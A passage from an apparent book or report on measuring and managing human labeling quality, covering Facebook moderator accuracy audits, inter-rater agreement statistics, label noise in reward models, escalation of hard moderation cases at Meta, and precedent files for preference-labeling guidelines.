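At Cognizant's Phoenix site, Facebook cared most about a metric it called accuracy, the share of a moderator's audited decisions that the auditors agreed with. The target was 95%. Newton reports that the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, stood at about 92% in early 2019 and had never held the target for long. Moderators whose own scores fell below 95% risked losing their jobs.

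The scores came from the weekly audits of 50 or 60 decisions per moderator. Correctly removing a post but choosing the wrong reason still counted as an error.

One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, criticized the accuracy score. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he said. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, Cognizant would count his decision as correct. Christopher Gray, who worked for another Facebook contractor in Dublin, had the opposite complaint. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that Gray deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead and marked the deletion as an error. The auditor may have applied the rule correctly, but Gray's score would have been the same if the auditor had been wrong.

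Miguel was right about what the score measured. The score is still useful if the auditor knows what Facebook intended, but most of the Phoenix auditors were also Cognizant employees. Clifford Jeudy, a moderator in Tampa, told Barrett that he got about two-thirds of his errors overturned on appeal.

### The luck in a weekly score

Suppose the auditors never make mistakes and pick 55 decisions at random. To reach 95%, a moderator needs 53 of them right, because 52 out of 55 is only 94.5%. Three errors are therefore enough to fail. For a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95%, the chance of making k errors is:

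P(k errors) = C(55, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(55−k)

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 55. The formula gives 6.0% for no errors, 17.2% for one and 24.5% for two. These add up to 47.7%, so a moderator who exactly meets Facebook's standard falls below target in about 52% of weeks. The same calculation for other moderators gives:

| True accuracy | Share of weeks with a score below 95% |
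|---|---|
| 98% | 10% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 92% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% |

The results also depend on rounding. In a week with 60 audits, a moderator can make three errors and pass, because 57 out of 60 is exactly 95%.

Auditing more decisions wouldn't be enough to protect a moderator whose true accuracy is right at the 95% target. They would still score below it about half the time, though by a smaller margin. A fair system also needs to set the cut-off for penalties somewhat below the target. To penalise a 95% moderator in no more than one review in twenty and catch a 92% moderator nine times out of ten, Facebook would need to audit about 550 decisions per review and set the cut-off near 93.5%. At 55 audits a week, each review would take ten weeks, and Facebook would have changed some of the rules in the meantime.

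The same audits are far more informative about a whole site. If auditors checked 55 decisions by each of Phoenix's roughly 1,000 moderators, chance would move the site's weekly average by only a fraction of a percentage point. Facebook could be confident that the site was missing its target, but much less confident about which moderators were responsible.

Some moderators had to meet a higher target. According to Barrett, Facebook's general goal for its sites was 98%, and Gray and his colleague Sean Burke said they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Barrett doesn't report how many of their decisions the auditors checked. If it was 55 a week, a moderator who was right 98% of the time would still have scored below 95% about one week in ten.

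Labeling projects have the same problem with gold items. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, used hidden test pairs for 5% of its comparisons and discarded all the labels of anyone who failed the checks. At that rate, someone who judges 400 pairs sees 20 gold items, and each mistake lowers their score by five percentage points. Twenty items are enough to catch someone clicking at random but too few to distinguish a good rater from a slightly better one.

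### Agreement beyond chance

Facebook's accuracy score is a form of raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two people give the same answer. Raw agreement is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common. A policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of the posts his team reviewed were essentially benign. If 90% of the audited posts were acceptable, a moderator who approved everything without looking would score 90%, two points below the site's average.

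Statisticians correct for this by asking how often two people would agree if each kept the same overall habits but answered without regard to the item. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two people, is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 100 items in each of two tasks. In the first, they choose between responses A and B, and each chooses A half the time. In the second, they flag responses that break a safety rule, and each flags five of the 100.

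| | Choosing A or B | Flagging violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A, or both flag | 40 | 1 |
| Both choose B, or neither flags | 40 | 91 |
| Raters disagree | 20 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The expected agreement for flagging is the chance that both raters flag an item (0.05 × 0.05) plus the chance that neither does (0.95 × 0.95), or 0.905. The raters agree on 92% of the items, but they both flagged only one of the nine responses that at least one of them flagged. A manager who looked only at raw agreement would conclude that the safety rule was clearer than the comparison rule.

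When two people checked materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, they agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Chance alone predicted 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. *SpecEval* (2025) reports low kappas among people who judged whether chatbots obeyed their developers' behaviour specifications, and attributes them to the high share of responses that complied. A low kappa in such a case may only mean that the sample held too few violations to tell whether the raters are bad, and the best response is to audit more of the items that somebody flagged.

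Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected measures over percentage agreement. They suggest Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for a larger group who all see the same items, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people see different items. Correcting for chance matters most for flags and yes-or-no rules. In an ordinary comparison with the responses in random order, the agreement expected by chance is close to 50%, so anyone can convert percentage agreement into a chance-corrected score, or the reverse.

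### What preference datasets report

The early figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between summaries, and with their hired labelers on 77%. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project (2022), the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening had no obvious benefit for consistency. In Anthropic's 2022 project, which used looser instructions, researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time. If raters choose A and B equally often, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to 0.26.

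Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 are not clearly better than earlier ones. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. The experts agreed most on law (0.503) and least on the arts (0.348). *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% human agreement on 300 samples, compared with a more usual 60–75%. *Reward Lightning* reports a kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 video pairs, after rounds of training that continued until agreement stopped changing.

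These agreement figures don't amount to a ranking of guidelines, because they also depend on how similar the compared responses are. The research-report team kept only the two best reports for each question, since a pair with an obvious winner would have been of little use for training its model. As chatbots improve, the differences between their responses get subtler, so agreement can stay flat or fall even while raters get better at their work.

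Developers also differ in what they delete before calculating agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) are unusually open about this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters marked each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw labels. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878.

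All three numbers are correct, but they describe different things. The 0.878 measures how consistent the surviving labels are. Only the 0.489 bears on whether the raters understood the guideline in the same way, because keeping only the most similar labels would make even raters who guessed look more consistent. The successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a kappa of 0.890 after the same kind of filtering. Similarly, *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.701 for a small group of PhD students, and the removal of 15% of its samples because the students could not reach a consensus.

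*HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports a difference between contractors that could affect any developer who uses more than one. Scale AI's raters, who handled general, science and coding questions, mostly rated one response "better" than the other. Raters from a second company, Translated, handled the multilingual questions, and their ratings clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. They also note that the multilingual questions may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the responses. A kappa calculated within each company's pool can't detect a difference between the companies, but sending both companies the same few hundred pairs would help to show whether the raters or the questions caused it.

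Raters also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is tiny, with a margin of error of at least ten points, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between raters would remain even if one person did all the labeling.

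That has led some researchers to treat human agreement as a ceiling for models. The research-report team calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, and takes its own model's 65.7% as evidence that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. This doesn't follow, because the bound holds only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the others. If every pair split the experts 83 to 17, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

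### Why raters disagree

A developer can learn from an agreement score that something is wrong, but not what. The tribunal ruling from the previous section, which quotes a manager's racist slur, illustrates three possible causes. A rater might choose the summary that calls the manager merely rude because they skimmed the ruling and missed the slur. Two raters might disagree because one thinks "respectful" means avoiding the word while the other thinks it means taking the victim's complaint seriously. Or they might interpret the guideline the same way but disagree about whether an exact record matters more than sparing readers the word.

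| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A rater misses an easy gold item, or corrects the answer on a second look | Training and feedback |
| Unclear rule | Raters are steady individually but explain their choices with different readings of one sentence | Redrafting, with examples |
| Difference of values | Raters read the sentence alike but rank the considerations differently | Keeping every rater's label in the data |

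More training won't fix an unclear rule, and may hide the problem if trainers at each site teach their own interpretation. When raters differ in their values, a company can't remove the difference by rewriting the rule, but it can specify whose values they should apply. For example, a company that wants short answers can say so in the rule, and raters who prefer long ones then have to follow it. This approach suits only raters who act as an extension of the company, in Coyne's sense.

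Carelessness seems to explain only a minority of the disagreement in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The team then studied samples of these disagreements by hand, sometimes assigning more than one cause to each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of cases, the user's request was vague and the two responses had interpreted it differently. Factual mistakes or garbled text played a part in 14% and 24%, and even then, some raters may have noticed the mistake and thought it minor.

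The researchers had to infer these causes, and their classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The broad finding is still plausible, because people differ about how long an answer should be.

Saving every rater's label doesn't ensure that a reward model will reflect their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave contested pairs score gaps much like those of pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label. Models that predict a range of scores for each response were noticeably better at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs. A developer could use such a model to find questions where the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

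Aiming for high agreement can also make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their coders agreed very well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Facebook's rule about the antisemitic cartoon had the same fault.

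### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Many developers deal with disagreement by removing the raters who seem least reliable. The evidence that this works is mixed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, removing the workers with the lowest agreement did not help, while taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Removing people can also change which content counts as harmful in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't express a preference. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Respondents without an opinion often make one up to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

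In two datasets of ratings, the researchers found people who scored identical or similar content very differently. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm scores of 100 and 0, although only the technical wording differed. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

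In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than the other half's. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not have screened these people out in advance.

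Dropping the inconsistent raters made the group stricter here, whereas average ratings would have stayed about the same if the inconsistency were harmless noise. A developer that cleans its data this way therefore also changes its safety policy, possibly without knowing it.

Inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%, because removing any group of raters will flip some close majorities. The scale may also add to the effect, because a person who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and very strict. The raters scored single items from 0 to 100, and choosing between two responses may be easier to do consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They recommend first finding out why a rater is inconsistent, and excluding or down-weighting labels only where they seem to reflect no real opinion.

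Repeating questions also won't reveal whether raters interpret them the same way. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be consistent with their own earlier answers. To find the difference, someone has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

### Agreement after a meeting

Raters can also discuss their disagreements. At GlobalLogic, the contractor whose workers rated Google's Gemini, several people judged the same responses, and those who differed held "consensus meetings". *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) quotes one rater who said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that discussion can improve accuracy,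 but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result.

This is one anonymous worker's account, and other teams may have held better meetings. But even polite meetings make agreement weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the raters' final answers are no longer independent. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a choice between two responses, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of pairs. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they instead meet after each disagreement and the more forceful rater always wins, recorded agreement rises to 100%, but the labels are right only 80% of the time, the same as if the forceful rater had worked alone.

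Facebook's moderators had a similar difficulty with informal discussions. During breaking news such as a mass shooting, they discussed among themselves whether a graphic image broke the rules. According to Newton, they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor to correct it.

Meetings still help raters find out why they disagreed, and particularly whether a sentence in the guideline can be read two ways. A developer can get that benefit with little extra work by saving each rater's first answer and reason before anyone talks, and calculating agreement only from those first answers. If the team needs a single final label, the guideline's owner can choose it, so that it doesn't depend on who argues harder.

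### What random errors do to a reward model

Random errors are the least harmful kind, but they still distort what a reward model learns. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A to response B, and careless mistakes flip 20% of all labels. A then receives the 90% of labels meant for it, less a fifth, plus a fifth of the 10% meant for B:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 90–10 preference should give a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The reward model is trained on labels split 74–26, so it learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. It still ranks A first, but by less than half the proper margin.

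If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the developer could simply multiply all the scores by a constant. They don't:

| Raters who truly prefer A | Labels for A after 20% flips | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random labeling errors shrink the strongest preferences the most. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as an 80–20 split, so the learned gap between two responses cannot exceed 1.39. Nearly everyone would reject a response that helps a user poison somebody, and that preference should count for much more than a mild preference for bullet points. With random errors, it still counts for more, but by a smaller factor.

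*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same pattern in reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with some of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in one model, while a larger model needed 33%. With 10% swapped, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to make most developers investigate. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks.

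*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) confirms that reward-model accuracy is robust to noisy labels. A reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 0.722 when three-quarters were. Its score fell close to guessing, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. A random label does less damage than a swapped one because it is sometimes right by luck. A developer will learn more about how noisy its labels are by having people judge a sample of pairs twice than by looking at a benchmark score.

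The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, which is probably not true in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more noise than simple ones. Much of that 39% may be honest disagreement. The estimate is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed in 2022, and neither figure shows who was right.

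Errors that depend on the prompt are harder to remove by averaging, because unsure raters may fall back on the same shortcut. Reward models behave similarly when labels carry little information. In the *Aligning to Illusions* experiments, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which made them uninformative. If tired or confused raters also favour the longer response, collecting more of their labels will strengthen the model's preference for length.

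## Escalating cases the rules do not settle

In 2018, a Facebook moderator could leave a reported post up, delete it, or escalate it to a colleague who knew more about that type of content. According to Vice, the colleague could escalate it again for a third review, and the hardest posts ended up with the Risk and Response team. That team settled them with policy and communications staff, by email or in quick meetings.

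Facebook tended to escalate posts connected with breaking news and posts that a journalist, government or politician had asked about. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, introduced a weekly meeting to discuss escalated content and decide what to raise with Mark Zuckerberg. An early employee called her "the court's highest authority", though staff tried to resolve cases without her.

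When no written rule applied, Risk and Response could make a "spirit of the policy" decision consistent with the company's earlier decisions. During the MeToo movement, for example, many women posted accounts of sexual abuse that technically broke Facebook's rules, and naming the men responsible raised questions under the bullying policy. The policy team thought people should be able to share these accounts. Risk and Response might rule on one such post, and the policy team would then try to write or amend a rule so that moderators everywhere treated similar posts alike. Staff presented the proposal to the Content Standards Forum as a "heads up" and worked on it for weeks or months.

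### A ruling that became a temporary rule

The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, shows the steps in more detail in a later case, *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023). The case concerns an April 2022 post in which a medical trade union asked people to donate medicines. Sri Lanka imports 85% of its medical supplies and had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. For safety reasons, Meta's rules prohibited requests for prescription drugs.

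A Meta team monitoring the crisis found the post, which no user had reported, and staff escalated it twice before it reached the Content Policy team. On April 27, Meta made an exception for all posts that offered or requested such drugs in Sri Lanka, and ordinary moderators then applied it. The exception was due to last two weeks, but Meta kept renewing it until November 10.

The Board agreed with the exception because enforcing a safety rule literally would have put people in danger, but it criticized how Meta managed exceptions. Meta had no clear criteria for starting or ending them and didn't tell users they existed. Meta also said this exception might cover posts in Sinhala from outside Sri Lanka, but didn't mention Tamil, the country's other official language. Meta had made similar exceptions for Cuba, Lebanon and Ukraine. The Board recommended that Meta consider writing an exception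 into the policy when it regularly uses that exception for the same purpose.

Someone who rules on a disputed preference label has to answer the same questions about scope. A ruling on one English prompt is of little use to other raters until they know which other prompts and languages it covers and how long it applies.

### Questions that never reached Facebook

Moderators at Cognizant's Phoenix site raised a hand when they had a question, and a subject matter expert came over. Asking took time, and Newton reports that managers wanted an explanation if a moderator's daily total fell into the 200s.

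Cognizant sometimes passed confusing questions on to Facebook, but every moderator Newton asked said managers discouraged this, apparently because they feared annoying the client. So Cognizant made up policy itself. For example, Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, and three former moderators said a team leader declared that images of choking were allowed unless the fingers depressed the person's skin.

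Moderators could check this rule in seconds, and it may well have made their decisions more consistent. But the rule came from a contractor, and moderators at another site could have been using a different one. The accuracy score was a poor safeguard because Cognizant's own auditors could mark a decision correct for following the team leader's rule.

A labeling contractor paid per comparison would have a similar reason to answer questions itself. A developer can check for this by comparing how many questions each site sends. If a large site sends almost none, the developer should find out who is answering them.

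### Rules that only specialists can apply

Meta lets only specialist teams enforce some rules, so ordinary moderators can't act even when a post clearly breaks one. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* describes a fake video, posted in September 2024, in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to endorse an online game. The audio didn't match his lip movements, and the download link led to a different game. More than 50 users reported the post, which drew over 600,000 views, but Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case.

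Meta let only specialists apply the rule against impersonating a famous person to defraud people. It argued that someone had to check whether the celebrity had really endorsed the product, and that ordinary moderators in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently. The Board replied that many fakes are easy to spot, and recommended giving ordinary moderators a list of signs such as mismatched sound.

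The Board's proposal is sensible, but it might not have been enough in this case. Meta had not prioritised either the user's report or the later appeal for human review, so a moderator with wider powers might never have seen the post. Escalation also needs a review queue that sends such cases to someone with the authority to decide them.

Queues were also a problem in cross-check, Meta's extra review for posts it might otherwise remove by mistake. One part, which Meta renamed Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024, covered a list of accounts, including those of government bodies, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. The other part used an algorithm to select posts from any account, based on factors such as how sensitive the topic was and how many people were likely to see the post.

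The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that a listed account's post could stay visible through five reviews before Meta removed it. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in the longest case. When the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, it drew 56 million views across Facebook and Instagram before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

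Posts that the algorithm selected were not guaranteed a review. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta reverted to its first decision and usually removed it. When reviewers checked posts from this queue, they found that about 70–80% broke no rule. The unreviewed posts may have included more violations, but the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was removing many of them wrongly.

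Cross-check also gave some users better access to exceptions. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply "spirit of the policy" exceptions and other specialist rules. Posts from listed accounts always reached those reviewers before Meta removed them. The Board therefore called it misleading to say that the same policies applied to everyone. Meta also failed to show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

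### Asking, skipping and marking a tie

Escalation was much simpler in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It had only about 40 contractors, who could get an answer directly from the rule's author in a shared chat room. That is harder with a workforce of thousands, and people who join later won't see the answer unless someone saves it.

The researchers could also respond by changing the question, and one such change can prevent hundreds of escalations. They had asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

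Whether the guideline's owner should answer a rater's question about an escalated case depends on the rater's role. An answer helps raters who judge on the company's behalf, but if raters are there to report what their community finds offensive, it replaces their view with the owner's. The owner can still explain to them what the question means. Coyne accepts that Anthropic's discussions of hard cases on Slack may have been necessary in practice.

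InstructGPT's raters could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and in the final evaluations they could mark a tie. Google went in the opposite direction in December 2024 with the GlobalLogic contractors who rated its Gemini chatbot. They had previously skipped prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, gives the new procedure:

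1. Raters should not skip prompts that require specialised knowledge.
2. They should rate the parts they understand.
3. They should add a note saying that they lack knowledge of the subject.

Contractors could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms to evaluate. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

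Google replied that raters also assess style and format. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) accepted much of this explanation but doubted that it would satisfy sceptics. Google has a point when style and accuracy are scored separately, because someone without medical training can judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is well organised. But if raters give only one overall preference, a rater who understands only the layout will prefer the better-organised answer even when it gives the wrong dose. The note helps only if somebody reads it and discounts that rating.

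A skip button alone also tells the developer little, because raters hesitate for different reasons. A better form would ask for the reason and use it to decide where the comparison goes:

| Why the rater hesitates | What the rater records | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | A tie | Nobody |
| The rater doesn't know the subject | A skip, naming the subject | A rater who knows it |
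| The user's request makes no sense | A skip, marked "unclear prompt" | Whoever selects the prompts |
| The guideline is silent or contradicts itself | A flag, quoting any relevant sentence | The guideline's owner |

### What a forced choice puts into reward data

Take the earlier example of the user who wants a racist forum post summarised in the author's own voice. Response A is a neutral summary in the third person, and response B imitates the author. The guideline doesn't cover such requests, and raters have to choose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) in favour of B, where p is the share of raters who choose B:

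| How raters choose | Share choosing B | Learned gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 0 |
| Many pick B because it is longer | 65% | 0.62 |
| A team leader tells 40% of the raters to pick B, and the rest guess | 70% | 0.85 |
| All sites adopt the team leader's rule, with 5% slips | 95% | 2.94 |

Guessing does the least damage, but it still trains the reward model to score A and B equally, which is wrong if the guideline's owner would have strongly preferred A. Marking a tie has much the same effect if the developer counts each tie as half a win for each response.

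The team leader's rule does more harm. Because 95% of raters follow it, the labels look like strong evidence of a shared preference, even though the guideline's owner has never considered the question. The reward model may then give high scores to responses that imitate racist authors, even in conversations no rater has seen.

### Keeping rulings as precedents

An owner who has ruled on the forum post shouldn't have to rule on it again the following week. Facebook's moderators had a 15,000-word document called "Known Questions", which gave extra guidance on difficult points. They had to consult it daily until Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines in 2018 to make it easier to search. Meta also describes a search function that covers its standards and training materials.

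Some AI researchers want to use past cases more systematically. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) contrasts two ways a person or an AI model can make a decision. They can apply abstract guidelines directly, or they can retrieve similar past cases, select the ones that apply, and decide based on those. Selection is a separate step because two cases can share many words and still raise different questions.

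*Case Repositories* (2023), which OpenAI funded through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants, proposes building a store of cases with help from experts, the public and language models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how the team carried out part of this proposal. Experts suggested which features of a case mattered, and a language model then varied an initial set of cases along those features. For the forum post, the features might include whether the author is real and whether the user plans to publish the summary.

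The approach is attractive because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. Examples can also guide a model more specifically than a phrase such as "avoid harm". But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes that benefit as theoretical, and its author has since begun collaborating with the team. The case for precedents is stronger when they supplement a written guideline, which is how *Case Repositories* presents them.

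*Case Law Grounding* notes that labelled examples are already cases in a broad sense, since a model trained on them bases its later decisions on them. A preference label is then a precedent without a reason, and a useful precedent file supplies the reason. An entry for the forum post could read:

> Case: A user pastes in a racist forum post and asks for a summary in the author's voice.  
> Ruling: Prefer a neutral summary in the third person.  
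> Reason: The user can learn what the post claims without the chatbot repeating the abuse as its own.  
> Scope: Real posts, articles and speeches in all languages.  
> Decided by: Guideline owner, March 3. Review by September 3.

Precedents can also conflict, so two raters can each follow a valid one and still disagree. Suppose the owner later rules that a chatbot may write a racist sheriff's speech for a student's play, because the audience needs to hear how he talks. Then a teacher asks for a short first-person version of a real propaganda speech for pupils to perform and analyse. A rater who searches for "racist speech, author's voice" may find the forum ruling and prefer a neutral summary, while another who searches for "student performance" may find the play ruling and prefer the first-person version.

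Legal systems often deal with such conflicts by preferring the higher authority, the later decision or the more specific rule. Here the same owner made both rulings, and the later one concerned fiction. The forum ruling covers real speeches but wasn't written with a classroom in mind. The reasons for the rulings are more helpful than their dates, because pupils analysing propaganda may need to hear its style, as the play's audience does. That favours the first-person version, but the owner should confirm it and link all three entries. Otherwise the next rater's answer will again depend on which search terms they use.

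### Staffing the queue

If raters flag 3% of a project's 10,000 daily comparisons, experts have 300 flags to review each day. At ten minutes per flag, that takes 50 hours. An expert who can spend six hours a day on flags can handle 36, so the project needs nine experts. With only seven, the queue grows by 48 flags a day and reaches 960 after 20 working days, which is nearly four days' work for the whole team.

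Many of those flags will raise the same question. Suppose the 300 flags come down to 36 questions, that sorting takes one minute per flag, and that an expert needs 20 minutes to read a few examples of each question and write a ruling:

300 × 1 minute + 36 × 20 minutes = 1,020 minutes = 17 hours

Three experts can now do the work of nine. If the precedent file already answers 12 of the 36 questions, the total falls to 13 hours. Raters must still apply the rulings to the 300 comparisons. At two minutes each, this takes another ten hours but doesn't need an expert. Grouping saves expert time unless the 300 flags raise 135 or more different questions.

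Escalated cases have to be sorted by the decision the rater couldn't make, rather than by topic. The forum post and the tribunal ruling discussed earlier both contain racist language, but for one the rater has to decide whose voice to use, and for the other whether to print a slur. A single ruling on "racist source texts" would probably get one of them wrong.

The 3% also depends on how the project treats raters who flag items. If flagging lowers a rater's pay or productivity score, as asking for help did in Phoenix, raters will flag less even if the guideline is no clearer. A project can test for this by including gold items that the guideline deliberately leaves open, where the correct answer is to flag.

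### Labels awaiting a ruling

Meta has to leave a post up or hide it while reviewers decide, and either choice affects users. The Board recommended hiding the most severe suspected violations meanwhile. A flagged comparison affects nobody until the developer trains a model on it, so the developer can keep it out of the reward data. The rater's provisional choice is still worth saving separately, because it shows how people read the guideline before the ruling.

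If training has to start before the ruling arrives, it is usually better to leave the comparison out than to count the provisional choice. Meta's practice of returning to its first decision worked badly for posts it had selected because that decision looked doubtful, and labels are flagged for the same reason.

Leaving comparisons out also weakens the reward model on difficult subjects, where flags cluster, even if only 3% of the data is lost overall. If 200 of the day's comparisons involve hateful source texts and raters flag 120 of them, the reward model loses 60% of its data on that subject and has to extrapolate from the easier cases. Experts should therefore rule first on questions that would otherwise leave a subject with almost no data, even if other questions have been waiting longer.

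Raters will also have judged some comparisons that raise the same questions without flagging them. If only one rater in four flags an unsettled case, then besides the 300 flagged comparisons there are another 900 where raters guessed. Those guesses are already in the reward data. After each ruling, someone has to search for the affected comparisons and have raters judge them again. They are harder to find than the flagged ones because their labels look like any others.

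## Changing the guidelines and tracking versions

Every ruling on an escalated case changes the guideline a little, so labels from before and after it may follow different standards. Labels can also shift when nobody has edited anything. Suppose raters compare summaries of the tribunal ruling that quotes a racist slur. In March most of them prefer a summary that leaves the word out, and in September most prefer one that prints it. Three things could explain this:

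- The guideline's owner changed the text, for example to allow quotation.
- The text stayed the same, but raters came to read it differently. After months of court documents, they may no longer think it disrespectful to print a slur in quotation marks.
- The items changed. By September a newer chatbot may have been writing the summaries, and printing the word only where the ruling turned on it.

Version drift is a change in the text of the guidelines or in how people interpret it. A change in the items being labeled is a separate problem that looks the same in the totals but needs a different remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and regular audits when raters' labels drift, and collecting new data when training has made a chatbot's responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

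*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) similarly warns that anyone who trains on its benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky has to allow for changes in what people post and in platforms' policies and labels. The benchmark's "finalized" guidelines changed after its two annotators discussed the first 31 posts on which they disagreed.

### Four sources of truth

One of the hate speech presentations that Vice obtained included a list of recent changes to it. Facebook had altered it more than 20 times in five months, sometimes several times within a few days. Only some changes to the internal rules also appeared in the public rules, and Facebook retrained moderators only for the less trivial changes.

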